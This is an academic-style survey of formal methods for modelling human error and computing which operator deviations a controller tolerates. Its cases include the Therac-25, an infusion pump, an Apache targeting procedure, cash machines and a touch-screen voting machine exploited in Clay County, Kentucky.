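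Zhang and colleagues treat pressing Up as the deviation, but Bolton and colleagues include it in the normal task. In their task model, the operator compares the displayed data with the prescribed treatment and presses Up if they do not match. Only pressing the wrong key counts as an error, and correcting it is part of the normal task, as it was at Tyler.

The researchers repeated the check without that one wrong key press and it passed, so no other single error could cause the overdose in this model. They then changed the interface so that the beam becomes ready only at the correct power level, and the new design was safe with up to four errors.

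### Misapplying the conditions

The psychologist James Reason classified errors by their cause. In a slip, the person knows how to do the task and intends to do it correctly, but does it wrong because their attention lapses, whereas in a mistake the plan is wrong. A task model assumes that the operator knows the task, so slips are the natural errors to add to it.

Bolton and Bass generate slips by leaving the actions alone and letting the operator misjudge the conditions. They add four transitions between the states of an activity:

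- Ready → Done although the completion condition is false. The person skips the activity.
- Executing → Done although the completion condition is false. The person stops too early.
- Executing → Executing although the repeat condition is false or the completion condition is true. The person repeats the activity needlessly.
- Ready → Executing although the precondition is false or the completion condition is true. The person starts an activity that the situation does not call for.

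In the pump task, a nurse who skips ChangeValue presses only ⟨Enter⟩, while the number is still wrong. A nurse who stops too early presses ⟨Up, Enter⟩, which also gives a wrong delay. Needless repetition makes the number wrong, but it is harmless if it is the only error, because the nurse then applies the repeat condition correctly and corrects the number.

In *Generating Erroneous Human Behavior from Strategic Knowledge in Task Models*, Bolton and Bass checked the whole pump this way. They tested whether it could ever give treatment with values that differ from the prescription. It could not when the nurse made no errors. When they allowed one error, the model checker took 70 seconds to find a sequence in which the nurse skipped the change to the delay, accepted the wrong number and later started the treatment.

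They tested two remedies. One was a pump that refuses to start until the nurse has reviewed the prescription. The other left the pump unchanged and trained the nurse always to review, which a hospital could do without the manufacturer's help. Each was safe with one error and failed with two. With the modified pump, the nurse skipped the same change twice, once while programming and again during the review. With the trained nurse, the second error was starting the treatment without the review.

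Two failures of attention are believable here, especially if the nurse has the same wrong idea both times, and Bolton and Bass say it is not immediately clear how to prevent them. Their first counterexamples with two errors were less believable, because the nurse had to confuse the delay screen with the screen for starting treatment. Bolton and Bass deleted that error from the model and ran the check again. This is convenient, but it makes the result depend partly on the analyst's opinion of what nurses might do.

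### What each method missed, and what it cost

Bolton, Molinaro and Houser report in *A Formal Method for Assessing the Impact of Task-based Erroneous Human Behavior* that neither method could reproduce the failure the other had found in these two devices.

The pump task shows why the method that changes actions has trouble with a skipped activity. In that method, the nurse always applies the conditions correctly, so if she omits Up, the repeat condition sends her back. She could get past ChangeValue with a wrong number only by misjudging the number. Bolton and Bass estimate that imitating such failures with single actions would need many errors and would also generate many sequences of no interest.

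The method that changes conditions has the opposite limitation. It affects whole activities and never inserts a stray key press into one of them. With one error it cannot produce the extra Up just before Enter, because Accept contains no Up and nothing reopens ChangeValue once it is done. The failure of the radiation machine likewise began with one wrong key. (Both methods can find some way of giving the pump a wrong delay. They differ in which sequences they find, and this matters because a remedy for one sequence may not prevent another.)

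The methods also need different amounts of computation. EOFM needs a variable with three values for every activity and action. In the method that changes actions, each additional error the analyst allows adds another repetition and another set of wrong actions to every action in the task. If this adds k variables, the number of possible combinations grows by a factor of 3ᵏ. Most combinations are unreachable, but the number of states still grew exponentially in tests by Bolton and colleagues. A task with only two actions exceeded the computer's 16 gigabytes of memory when they allowed eight errors and gave the operator 16 possible actions.

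Changing the conditions adds transitions, but the only new variable is the counter. If the rest of the model has N possible states, a model with up to m errors has at most N × (m + 1), so its size grows at most linearly with m. Bolton and Bass observed this linear growth for every maximum from 0 to 16.

### One taxonomy for both

Bolton's 2017 taxonomy combines Hollnagel's focus on what an observer would see with Reason's focus on what the person failed to attend to. It classifies an error by the rule of the task model that the person breaks. The observable error is identified by where in the task tree the person breaks the rule, and the failure of attention by which condition they neglected.

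Errors in the timing or order of the task have four modes. In an intrusion, an activity or action executes when it should not. In an omission, it counts as done when it should not. In a restart, an activity starts over without reason, and in a delay, the person fails to move on. Two more modes concern information. In a substitution, the person gives the device a wrong value or gives the right value to the wrong control. In a misremembrance, the person makes the same kind of error in memory. Bolton derives 41 types of error for activities and 11 for actions by combining the modes with the specific conditions that the person neglects.

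In the pump task, the taxonomy includes both of the failures that separated the older methods. The skipped change is an omission, in which ChangeValue goes from Ready to Done while the number is wrong. The neglected condition is the comparison with the prescription. The stray key press is an intrusion, in which Up goes from Done back to Executing. A pause by the nurse before Enter would be a delay. The task has no misremembrance because the nurse does not have to remember anything. If she first memorised the delay setting from a chart, she could memorise it wrongly and then carefully enter the wrong number.

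Bolton, Molinaro and Houser built this taxonomy into the translator in 2019. As before, the analyst sets a maximum number of errors, and can also restrict them to certain activities or modes. They repeated both older case studies with the new method, allowing at most one error anywhere in the task, and found both failures. They also confirmed that the earlier remedies, a power check in the radiation machine and a compulsory review in the pump, withstood any single error from the larger set.

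The check takes longer with the larger set. Checking the radiation machine took under three seconds, but finding the pump's failure took about three and a half hours, and confirming its remedy took almost three hours. Bolton and Bass had needed 24 minutes to confirm the compulsory review against slips alone, on a less powerful computer.

In the benchmarks, the number of states grew linearly as the maximum number of errors rose from 0 to 16. Each additional error added about 56 states for a task with one action, about 4,500 for a task with two, and about 30 million for a task with four. The method therefore scales well with the number of errors but poorly with the number of actions, and real procedures usually have more than four actions.

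### The Apache helicopter

The third case study in the 2019 work was a procedure for Apache attack helicopter pilots. In the model, a border separates friendly targets from hostile ones. The pilot selects a location in the flight computer and flies there. On reaching a target, the pilot reads the location over the radio and fires only after receiving clearance. The safety property is that the pilot never fires at a target on the friendly side.

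The property held for a pilot who made no errors. The researchers then ran 56 separate checks, each allowing errors in only one activity or action, because the model checker would have stopped at the first failure if they had allowed every error at once. The checks took 34 hours in total and found 39 errors that could lead to friendly fire.

Bolton and colleagues sort the 39 errors into ten kinds, and 23 of the errors belong to a single kind, in which the pilot does something else instead of asking for clearance. In two others, the pilot fires at the wrong time. No change to the flight computer could prevent that without also preventing the pilot from firing at all, so this finding provides little information about the design.

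Six errors are more informative. In these, the pilot remembers the wrong location and asks for clearance to fire there. The person on the radio correctly confirms that this location is hostile, and the pilot then fires at the friendly target in front of the helicopter. The pilot has followed every step, but the radio check does not include comparing the location the pilot reads out with the helicopter's actual position.

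This resembles real incidents. Bolton and colleagues cite a US General Accounting Office report on an Apache crew that fired on its own side in the 1991 Gulf War, and they take the match as evidence that the method is valid. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because they also took the description of the procedure from that report and set out to reproduce the failures it documents. The other nine kinds of failure have no counterpart in the accident records, and the researchers had no helicopter on which to test them, so these failures remain plausible predictions.

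### Cognitive and probabilistic models

EOFM generates errors by breaking the rules of a task, but it does not explain why a person would break them. Researchers who use cognitive models try to derive the errors from a theory of how people think. Paul Curzon, Rimvydas Rukšėnas and Ann Blandford did much of this work. As Bolton and colleagues summarise it, the analyst describes the person's goals, beliefs and knowledge of the device, along with the information the interface provides and the actions available. The model then selects actions by general rules, and with some designs it omits or repeats a step.

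A post-completion error occurs when a person reaches the main goal and forgets a step that should follow, like a customer who takes the cash and leaves the card in a cash machine. A cognitive model predicts this error where the goal is satisfied before the task is finished. Later versions account for how noticeable a cue is and how much the person has to keep in mind. Researchers have also compared novices with experts.

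These models need a theory of every relevant mental process, and they miss any error whose cause the theory leaves out. *Capturing the distinction between task and device errors in a formal model*, by Huang, Ruksenas and colleagues, tests one such model against an independent experiment. The model reproduced the distinction between task-specific and device-specific errors but showed weaknesses with initialisation errors. A test like this can reveal a gap in the theory, which is harder with a method that generates every error the rules allow.

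An engineer who receives 39 possible errors also wants to know which of them to fix first. Bolton, Zheng and Kang (2021), in *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior*, therefore attach probabilities to the errors in the taxonomy. They take these from CREAM, Hollnagel's method for estimating human reliability. The analyst rates nine working conditions, such as training, available time and the quality of procedures, and counts +1 for each that improves performance and −1 for each that impairs it. If the sum is S, the probability of an error is

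P = 10^(C + aS² + bS + c)

The constants C, a, b and c depend on whether the person is observing, interpreting, planning or acting. For a physical action, the formula gives about 1% when S = 0 and about 0.1% when S = 4.

The researchers compared two designs of cash machine, one that returns the card after the cash and one that returns it before. The task is complete once the user has the cash, so in the cash-first machine the completion condition is true while the card is still inside, and a single omission leaves it there. With S = 4, the model predicted that 4.5% of users would leave their card in the cash-first machine, significantly more than in the other. Experiments on interfaces prone to post-completion errors had found a rate of about 5%.

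That agreement is encouraging, but it is only one comparison, and the researchers assumed the value of S instead of measuring it. The model also predicted that even with the better design, people would leave the card or the cash behind in 6.4% of withdrawals, which is hard to believe for such a familiar task. Bolton and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions seem high, but argue that ranking the designs correctly matters more than the exact figures.

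Computing the probabilities also takes a lot of time and memory. An exhaustive check of the cash machine ran for more than 24 hours before using up the computer's 128 gigabytes of memory. The researchers had to estimate the results from 25,000 random runs, which took less than a minute. Sampling lacks the main advantage of model checking, because a dangerous sequence that is rare enough may not occur in any of the runs.

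### Errors outside the written task

All EOFM-based methods start from a task that an analyst has written down, so they can generate only departures from that task. Bolton and colleagues raise this objection themselves. A customer might insert the wrong card or the right one backwards, but the model of the cash machine cannot produce either error unless the analyst has included picking up a card and choosing which way to turn it. An analyst who thought to include those actions would probably have thought of the errors too.

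The same applies to the pump, whose task model includes the buttons but not the power cable. No setting of the maximum would therefore generate a case where a nurse unplugs the pump. The model also includes only one person, so it would not generate a case where a relative presses the patient's button.

An analyst can know all the actions in a task without foreseeing all the ways they can go wrong together. The analyst who modelled the radiation machine had to include X, Up, E, Enter and B, because the normal task uses them, but did not have to suspect that typing X first and correcting it would be fatal. The generator tries such combinations systematically, whereas older techniques required an expert to insert each error by hand.

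To find actions missing from the task model, Bolton and colleagues suggest, as future work, formal models of affordances, which are the actions that an object's shape and surroundings make possible. If a card slot accepts a card either way up, for example, the model would include inserting the card backwards even if the analyst had not thought of it. For now, an analyst can run the unrestricted check for any property that should hold whatever the operator does, and use the task model only for properties that depend on sensible behaviour.

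A less obvious problem is that the modelled operator cannot abandon a task. Suppose the nurse presses Enter instead of Up while the delay is still wrong. The pump moves to the next screen, but ChangeValue is not complete, so she keeps pressing Up there, waiting for the delay to become correct even though she can no longer change it. She never starts the treatment, and the model checker reports no violation from this error. Bolton and Bass acknowledge that EOFM does not let people abandon a task or resume it later. A real nurse would probably go on to the next value or turn the pump off and begin again, but the check does not cover either action.

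## Computing which deviations a controller tolerates

The methods in the previous section generate particular errors and test the controller against them. Researchers have also computed the set Δ of all deviations under which the property still holds. Δ shows how far people can depart from the expected behaviour before the safety proof stops applying, and it includes departures that nobody thought to list as errors. An earlier definition of Δ uses traces and a later one uses transitions.

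### Tolerated traces

In 2020 Zhang and colleagues defined Δ as the largest set of new traces that the environment can add while the controller still satisfies the property. To compute it, they first find the controller's weakest assumption, which is the largest set of traces that the controller permits and that keep it safe. They use the method of Giannakopoulou and colleagues:

1. Compose the controller with the property, including its error state, and hide every action that the environment does not share.
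2. Treat a state as an error if hidden actions alone can lead from it to the error state. No user can prevent such a violation, because the machine can cause it without any further input.
3. Make the result deterministic, so that each trace leads to a single state.
4. Delete the error state and all transitions into it.

They then subtract the normal behaviour. Δ consists of the traces in the weakest assumption that the normative environment cannot produce.

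As noted earlier, the weakest assumption for the press without an interlock is P itself. Subtracting the worker's plan leaves infinitely many traces, such as ⟨close, close⟩, ⟨close, close, start⟩ and ⟨close, start, close⟩. To get a finite list, Zhang and colleagues group the traces by the last state in which the person was still following the plan and the first unexpected action. They keep the shortest trace from each group. The press has two groups:

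- ⟨open⟩: in O, the worker tries to open a guard that is already open.
- ⟨close, close⟩: in G, the worker closes a guard that is already closed.

Every other tolerated trace is normal work, then one of these two departures, then any sequence of events in which the press never starts with the guard open.

A trace records what the person did but not why. To explain a trace, Zhang and colleagues use a second model with labelled faults and search for the shortest sequence of faults that produces it. For the Therac-25, they built this model by adding errors to an EOFM task, much as Bolton and Bass do. The tool attributed the trace ⟨X, Up, E, Enter, B⟩ to one error, an unexpected press of Up. The fault model is needed only to explain deviations, not to find them, so Δ can contain deviations that match no known fault.

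Zhang and colleagues analysed the alternating bit protocol, which is designed to deliver messages over an unreliable channel. They modelled the normal environment as a channel that never loses, duplicates or corrupts a message. Their tool took 1.3 seconds to find 107 groups of tolerated deviations, and combinations of loss, duplication and corruption explained 99 of them. In the other eight, the sender receives an acknowledgement that the receiver never sent, which could happen if an attacker controlled the channel. According to Zhang and colleagues, nobody had known that the protocol tolerates this. Testing it only against loss, duplication and corruption would not have revealed it.

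They also analysed a naive protocol that assumes a perfect channel. They expected it to tolerate no deviations, but it tolerated four kinds of corrupted message because their property only required inputs and outputs to alternate, not to match. A large Δ can therefore mean that the property is too weak, so it is worth checking why a controller tolerates a deviation before calling it robust.

The trace definition has an odd consequence for interlocks, because it counts only traces that the controller permits. Suppose the press gets an interlock that blocks *start* while the guard is open. The trace ⟨start⟩ is now impossible, so it does not count as a tolerated deviation, and Δ is exactly the same as it was without the interlock. (The redesigned Therac-25 does come out better than the original under this definition, because the dangerous sequence of keys is still possible and has become safe.)

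### Tolerated transitions

Meira-Góes and colleagues describe deviations as sets of transitions added to E, as in the first section. Their Δ is a collection of such sets. It depends on an environment constraint, P_env, which excludes deviations that are impossible or of no interest, and it satisfies four conditions:

1. Every d in Δ is tolerated: C‖E_d ⊨ P.
2. For every tolerated deviation that satisfies the constraint, Δ has a member that contains it.
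3. No member of Δ contains another.
4. Every d in Δ satisfies the constraint: E_d ⊨ P_env.

Together, the second and third conditions mean that Δ contains only the maximal deviations. This loses no information, since a controller that tolerates d also tolerates every subset of d. Meira-Góes and colleagues prove that exactly one Δ meets all four conditions. It always has at least one member, because the controller tolerates the empty deviation.

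The press is small enough to work out by hand. With two states and three actions, there are 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 possible transitions. The worker's plan already has three, which leaves nine to add. For now, there is no environment constraint.

| Added transition | What the worker does | Shortest violation |
|---|---|---|
| (O, close, O) | closes the guard but carries on as if it were open | none |
| (O, open, O) | tries to open a guard that is already open | none |
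| (G, close, G) | pushes the closed guard down again | none |
| (G, close, O) | pushes the closed guard down again, then goes back to the beginning of the plan | none |
| (G, start, O) | starts the press, then goes back to the beginning without opening the guard | none |
| (O, start, O) | starts the press with the guard open | ⟨start⟩ |
| (O, start, G) | starts the press with the guard open, then carries on as if it were closed | ⟨start⟩ |
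| (O, open, G) | pulls at the open guard, then carries on as if it were closed | ⟨open, start⟩ |
| (G, open, G) | opens the guard and carries on as if it were closed | ⟨close, open, start⟩ |

The five harmless transitions are also harmless together. With all of them added, the worker can be in O while the guard is closed but can never be in G while the guard is open, and the worker starts the press only from G. The press therefore tolerates all 2⁵ = 32 subsets of these five. Any set that includes one of the other four transitions is unsafe, so the press tolerates only 32 of the 2⁹ = 512 possible deviations. Δ has a single member, the set of all five harmless transitions.

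With an interlock on *start*, the press tolerates all 512 subsets of the nine transitions, and the single member of Δ contains all nine. This definition accounts for the interlock's effect because, under it, the worker can attempt actions that the controller then blocks.

The five transitions also contain more detail than the two representative traces. Two of the transitions, (O, open, O) and (G, close, G), are enough to produce every tolerated trace. The other three add no traces, but they describe a worker who loses track of the plan, which an engineer may want to know about.

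### Deviations that are safe only separately

Δ can have several members, because two deviations that are each harmless can be dangerous together. Meira-Góes and colleagues give a small abstract example in which the environment has states 1, 2 and 3. Action *a* leads from 1 to 2, and action *b* can follow it. The controller blocks *b*, and the property allows *a* at most twice.

Transitions labelled *b* can be added freely, since the controller blocks them anyway. The question is which *a*-transitions can be added without making three *a*'s in a row possible from state 1. There are three maximal answers, all of which include the normal transition 1→2:

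- 1→2, 1→3 and 2→3. The longest path is 1→2→3.
- 1→2, 1→3 and 3→2. The longest path is 1→3→2.
- 1→2, 3→1, 3→2 and 3→3. No path reaches 3, so the transitions that leave it never happen.

Adding either 2→3 or 3→2 alone is safe, but adding both lets the environment alternate between states 2 and 3 forever. An engineer who tested the deviations one at a time would approve both. In the third answer, the transitions out of state 3 are safe only while no transition leads into it, so a later change to the workflow could make them dangerous.

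### Finding Δ by solving a game

The simplest way to compute Δ is to check every set of added transitions and keep the maximal ones that pass, but this quickly becomes infeasible because n candidate transitions form 2ⁿ sets. Shih and colleagues calculate that a manufacturing cell with one machine and one buffer, modelled with six states and three actions, has 2¹⁰¹ possible deviations. After a language model reduced the candidates to 26, checking every combination still did not finish within 24 hours.

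Meira-Góes and colleagues instead treat the search as a game, in which a player tries to avoid the error by disabling transitions. The player may disable added transitions but must leave the normal ones alone. For the press without an interlock, their algorithm works like this:

1. Add every possible transition to E. The worker can now do anything in any state.
2. Compose the result with C and P. The combined states record the worker's place in the plan and the position of the guard: (O, open), (O, closed), (G, open) and (G, closed), plus the error state.
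3. Find the states from which the player can always avoid the error. (G, open) is not one of them, because the normal transition (G, start, G) leads from there to the error and the player cannot disable it. The algorithm then looks for states from which a normal transition leads to (G, open), and would remove those too, but there are none. The three remaining states make up the winning set.
4. Go through the subsets of the winning set. Skip any subset that lacks the initial state, (O, open), or that a normal transition leaves. Of the seven non-empty subsets, only two remain: the whole winning set, and the pair (O, open) and (G, closed).
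5. For each of these, delete from E every added transition that leads out of the subset. For the whole winning set, the algorithm deletes the four unsafe transitions in the table above, which leaves the five safe ones. For the pair, it also deletes the three transitions that lead to (O, closed), which leaves two.
6. Discard any deviation that another one contains. The set of two is part of the set of five, so only the set of five remains.

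The subsets are necessary because one transition of E can appear at several places in the combined system. For example, (O, start, O) is dangerous in (O, open) but harmless in (O, closed). The worker's plan does not record the position of the guard, so a deviation cannot allow the transition in only one of these states. If the player disables it anywhere, the algorithm has to delete it everywhere. A player who avoids (O, closed) has to delete different transitions from a player who permits it. With the press, one choice is clearly better, but in the example with *a* and *b*, different choices lead to the three different maximal deviations.

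### The environment constraint

Some of the nine transitions may be physically impossible. For example, if *open* and *close* stand for actual movements of the guard, nobody can open an open guard or close a closed one. An analyst can express this as an environment constraint, a safety property that E_d must satisfy even without the controller.

Only (O, start, O) satisfies this constraint. Each of the other eight either breaks the rule at once or leads to a state where the worker's next normal step can break it. For example, after (G, start, O) the worker is at the beginning of the plan with the guard already closed, and the next step is to close it.

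That leaves two deviations, the empty one and {(O, start, O)}. The press without an interlock tolerates only the empty one, and the press with an interlock tolerates both. The constraint reduces the kinds of departure that the press without an interlock appears to tolerate from five to none, so Δ is hard to interpret without knowing the constraint. The analyst also has to choose the constraint carefully, because this one would wrongly exclude something workers do if *close* can also mean pushing down on a closed guard to make sure it has latched.

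Meira-Góes and colleagues suggest that designers who know little about the environment start with no constraint, examine the resulting Δ, and use it to write a constraint for the next round.

P_env has to be kept separate from P because P_env constrains the environment alone, while P constrains the controller and environment together. Suppose P_env rules out workers attempting to start the press with the guard open. If it were merged into P, only the combined system would have to satisfy this rule. The interlock would enforce it, so the analysis would accept workers who do attempt it, even though the analyst meant to exclude them.

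The algorithm therefore runs in two stages. It first finds the largest environments that satisfy the constraint, using P_env as the property and a controller that allows everything. It then runs again within each of these environments, using P and the real controller, combines the results, and removes any deviation that another one contains.

### How long the computation takes

The main algorithm runs in O(2^(|Q_E| · |Q_C| · (|Q_P| − 1))) time, where |Q_E|, |Q_C| and |Q_P| are the numbers of states in the environment, controller and property. The exponent counts the combined states without the error state. For the press, the exponent is 2 × 1 × 2 = 4, so the algorithm examines at most 16 subsets instead of 512 deviations. For the faulty Therac-25 model, it is 5 × 21 × 4 = 420, and a bound of 2⁴²⁰ is too large to guarantee a practical running time.

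The winning sets are much smaller than this bound suggests. For the faulty Therac-25, they had between 28 and 37 states once the constraint applied, but a set of 37 states still has about 137 billion subsets. Meira-Góes and colleagues therefore added a heuristic that skips subsets whose states are not connected to each other, because these lead to the same deletions as smaller subsets. The heuristic never changes the result, but in the worst case it saves no computation.

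These are the results from their tool on a laptop:

| Model | Maximal deviations | Transitions in the largest | Time with the heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example with *a* and *b* | 3 | 13 | 0.4 s |
| Therac-25, faulty | 4 | 21 | 4.9 s |
| Therac-25, repaired | 4 | 26 | 0.9 s |
| Therac-20 | 4 | 26 | 0.6 s |
| Voting machine | 1 | 12 | 0.5 s |
| Oyster fare system | 1 | 4 | 0.5 s |
| PCA pump | 1 | 15 | 1.9 s |

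Without the heuristic, only the example with *a* and *b* finished within five minutes, so the method needs the heuristic to be usable on these models. The environments are small, with at most 11 states, so the timings do not show that the method would work for a complete hospital procedure. The pump took less time than the faulty Therac-25, although its controller has five times as many states. This is probably because the pump's constraint reduced the winning set from 1,396 states to 34.

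Meira-Góes and colleagues write that the Oyster fare system tolerates no deviation, but their entry for it lists one maximal deviation with four transitions, which seems to contradict the text. Passengers in London tap an Oyster card on a gate at the start and end of a journey. The expected passenger uses the same card both times, either an Oyster card or a credit card. The property rules out an incomplete journey, in which the passenger taps in with one card and out with the other.

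The difference arises because the algorithm starts with all transitions and never deletes a normal one, so every set it returns includes all the normal transitions. The four transitions for Oyster are almost certainly just the four normal taps, in and out with each card. Counted the same way, the maximal deviation for the press has eight transitions instead of five. The sizes given earlier for the Therac machines and the pump also include normal transitions. The comparison between the Therac machines is still valid because both have the same environment.

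### Properties with a single maximal deviation

Δ is much easier to compute for some properties. An invariance property forbids certain states of the environment, however the system reached them. For these properties, Meira-Góes, Kang and colleagues (2021) proved in *On tolerance of discrete systems with respect to transition perturbations* that Δ has only one member if the controller meets a further condition. To find it, they start with all possible transitions and remove those that lead from a safe state to a forbidden one through an action the controller uses in the safe state. The remaining transitions are safe together, because here whether a transition is dangerous doesn't depend on which others are present.

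The computation takes O(|Q|² M² |Act|) steps, where M is the number of states in the controller's memory. The test case was a drone that must avoid a second drone, which normally patrols a building clockwise. The computation took 0.01 seconds for a model with 20 states and 31 seconds for one with 640. The tool ran out of memory at 5,120 states, where there are about 262 million possible transitions.

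The further condition is that the controller never chooses an action that could lead to a forbidden state in the normal model, even after a history that cannot normally occur. A controller can be safe in normal operation and still violate this condition. In the counterexample that Meira-Góes and colleagues give, the controller makes a dangerous choice only after visiting states 1, 2, 1 and 4 in that order. One added transition goes from 1 to 2, and another goes from 1 to 4. Either is harmless alone, but together they make this sequence possible, so Δ has at least two members.

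The theorem also depends on how one compares deviations. In the 2021 work, a deviation ranks higher if it lets the controlled system do more. A transition from a state the system never reaches adds no behaviour, so Δ need not include it separately. The 2023 definition compares sets of transitions directly, so Δ must include such a transition, as in the third answer of the example with *a* and *b*. Under that definition, even an invariance property can have several maximal deviations.

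Shih and colleagues seem to overlook that the 2021 theorem does not guarantee a single maximal deviation when deviations are compared by inclusion. In their manufacturing cell, a supervisor has to keep a buffer from overflowing. They compared deviations by inclusion, found a single maximal one with 15 of 18 candidate transitions, and write that this agrees with the theorem.

### Comparing controllers and properties

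An engineer who knows Δ for two controllers with the same environment, property and constraint can compare them by inclusion, as Meira-Góes and colleagues did for the two Therac machines. The press with an interlock is strictly more tolerant than the press without one, because its set of nine transitions contains the other's set of five. Two controllers are incomparable if each tolerates a deviation that the other does not.

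An engineer can also compare two properties for the same controller. For the original Therac-25 interface, Zhang and colleagues compared their overdose property with a stronger one that also forbids an electron beam while the spreader is in place, which would cause an underdose. The tool found one representative trace, ⟨E, Up, X, Enter, B⟩, that is safe for the first property but not for the second. The trace represents a quick change from electrons to X-rays.

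Such a comparison is useful because some requirements matter more than others. Making a design more tolerant usually makes it more complicated, and Zhang and colleagues suggest it may be cost-effective to do so only for the most critical properties.

Comparing controllers by Δ alone favours those that do less. In the drone example, a controller that keeps the drone in one safe place tolerates any movement by the patrol, while one that lets the drone explore tolerates less. The most tolerant controller disables every action. Δ is therefore most useful for comparing controllers that do the same job, like the two Therac machines.

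### Limits and extensions

Δ does not depend on how often each deviation occurs, so it does not measure how likely a controller is to be safe. The press tolerates 32 of 512 deviations, or one in 16, but this does not mean workers are safe one time in 16. Δ would be the same whether workers often push the guard down twice and hardly ever start the press with it open, or the reverse.

The method also adds no states to the environment, so it cannot describe a person who makes an error only once. If (O, open, O) is part of a deviation, the worker can pull at the open guard any number of times. A constraint that allows this at most once would exclude the transition altogether. Bolton and colleagues can limit the number of errors because their models contain a counter. An analyst who wants the same limit here has to add a counter to E beforehand. Meira-Góes and colleagues plan to consider additional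 states in future work.

Both definitions of Δ are also limited to safety properties. *Non-Blocking Robustness Analysis in Discrete Event Systems* (Dony, 2025) studies deviations that remove transitions rather than add them. It checks whether the system remains non-blocking, which means that a goal state stays reachable from every state. Dony proves that a state becomes blocked exactly when every path from it to the goal contains a deleted transition. The analysis therefore looks for the smallest sets of deletions that cut all the paths from some state to the goal. If the goal is for the press to return to O, the system tolerates the loss of (G, start, G), but without (G, open, O) the worker can never leave G.

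A non-blocking check catches some omissions that a safety analysis misses, but non-blocking is weaker than liveness. It requires that a path to the goal exists, but not that anyone takes it, so the check would still miss the nurse who never comes back.

Meira-Góes and colleagues also leave partial observation for later work. Their controllers observe every action in the model, but a real PCA pump cannot detect who pressed its button.

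They also leave for later stochastic systems, in which an action can lead to different states with different probabilities. These are usually modelled as Markov decision processes. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) describes a robust version, in which each state and action has a set of possible probability distributions over the next state. The set can represent uncertainty about how often something goes wrong. However, it is given as part of the model, whereas an analysis like the one above would compute how large it could become before the property fails.

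*Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) defines a limit on the deviations a controller can tolerate, for controllers that learn by trial and error in a simulator. Here a deviation is a change in numerical parameters, such as how strongly a car responds to steering. The controller's tolerance is the largest set of parameter values for which every possible run satisfies the requirement.

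Zhang and colleagues consider this set intractable to compute, because the system is random and the controller is a neural network whose inner workings the analysis cannot use. They instead search for the smallest change that causes a violation, since small changes are more likely in practice. An outer search proposes changes to the parameters, and an inner search looks for the worst run under each change.

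They tested the two-layer search on six simulated systems. On four of them, a conventional single search also found violations, but the two-layer search found a smaller harmful change each time. On a fifth, a lunar lander, the single search found no violations, while the two-layer search found 74. With only the single search, they could easily have judged the lander tolerant. The two-layer search can also miss violations, whereas the algorithm for transition systems proves that the controller tolerates every deviation in Δ.

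## Deliberate deviation: election officials and other insiders

The people in the earlier models want the machine to work properly, but some of the people who run voting machines may want them to record the wrong vote. Zhang et al. and Meira-Góes et al. study this problem with a model of the iVotronic, a touch-screen voting machine used in a Kentucky county. Their models include an honest voter and a corrupt election official.

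### The voting machine model

The interface has four screens, which ask for a password, a candidate, a vote and a confirmation. The actions *pass*, *select* and *vote* each lead to the next screen. *Confirm* records the vote and returns the machine to the password screen. *Back* leads from the confirmation screen to the vote screen, and from the vote screen to the candidate screen.

The booth is either empty or occupied by one person, the voter or the official. The official can enter whenever it is empty and press any button, but cannot perform *pass* because only the voter knows the password (Kang, 2023, *Reasoning about the Robustness of Protocols*).

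The property is integrity, which requires the system to record the vote that each voter selected. The expected voter enters the booth, types the password, selects a candidate, presses *vote*, confirms and leaves.

The property holds for this voter, even though the official is corrupt. The voter leaves only after confirming, so the machine shows the password screen whenever the booth is empty. An official who goes in then cannot do anything. The model checker tries every sequence of buttons available to the official, so the proof covers a determined insider, but only if every voter confirms.

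Zhang and colleagues then add one transition, in which the voter leaves the booth without confirming. This is a post-completion error, like leaving a card in a cash machine. The model checker now finds a violation:

| Who acts | Action | Screen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Voter | enters the booth | password |
| Voter | *pass* | selection |
| Voter | *select* | vote |
| Voter | *vote* | confirmation |
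| Voter | leaves | confirmation |
| Official | enters the booth | confirmation |
| Official | *back* | vote |
| Official | *back* | selection |
| Official | *select* (another candidate) | vote |
| Official | *vote* | confirmation |
| Official | *confirm* | password |

The machine has recorded the official's choice as the voter's. All of the official's actions were already in the normative environment, and the deviation consists only of the voter's early exit. The violation needs both people:

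| | Voter always confirms | Voter may leave without confirming |
|---|---|---|
| Official never touches the machine | property holds | property holds |
| Official may press any button | property holds | property fails |

(If the voter leaves early and the official is honest, the vote may never count. That is a liveness failure, which the safety check ignores.)

A team that studied voters' mistakes but assumed honest officials would approve this machine, and so would a team that studied corrupt officials but assumed careful voters. The voter's mistake and the official's crime are harmless separately but dangerous together, like the two deviations in the previous section's abstract example.

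### The same tolerance for two properties

Meira-Góes and colleagues computed which deviations the machine tolerates and found a single maximal one. Under this deviation, a voter who has typed the password never leaves without confirming. Leaving before typing the password would do no harm, because the machine would still be on the password screen.

They computed the maximal deviation for two properties. The stricter one forbids the official from selecting, voting or confirming at any time, and the weaker one forbids only confirming. A controller tolerates at least as much deviation under a weaker property, and often more, so they were surprised to get the same result for both.

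The result holds because an official who can select or vote can also go on to confirm, as the machine does not check who is pressing the buttons after the password screen. Any deviation that violates the stricter property therefore violates the weaker one too. Their explanation instead states the converse, that an official who can confirm can also select and vote. If confirming also required the password, as Meira-Góes and colleagues suggest, an official could still change the selection but could not record it. The machine would then tolerate more deviations under the weaker property than under the stricter one.

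Both properties are slightly stronger than integrity. An official who finds an unfinished ballot and presses *confirm* violates both, although the machine records the voter's choice. The simplification is harmless for this machine, because an official who can confirm can also go back and choose someone else.

### Clay County, Kentucky

Both groups of researchers say that election officials actually committed this fraud. Zhang and colleagues place it in a 2010 election, but 2010 was the year of the convictions. The Sixth Circuit's appeal opinion, *United States v. Adams et al* (2013), describes an alleged scheme in Clay County that ran from 2002 to 2007 and covered the 2002, 2004 and 2006 elections.

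For most of that time the scheme was to buy votes. Candidates pooled money, and corrupt poll workers checked that the paid voters chose the right names. According to the opinion, the county introduced electronic voting machines in 2006, and the conspirators then began to steal votes as well. Poll workers told voters they did not need to press "cast ballot" on the last screen. After a voter left, a poll worker went into the booth, changed the ballot and cast it.

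A jury convicted all eight defendants on every charge on 25 March 2010. The Sixth Circuit vacated all the convictions and ordered a new trial on 17 July 2013 because of the combined effect of several errors in the trial judge's rulings on evidence. All eight later pleaded guilty to a racketeering conspiracy, as the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Kentucky, reported in *Former Clay County Officials Admit To Racketeering Conspiracy*.

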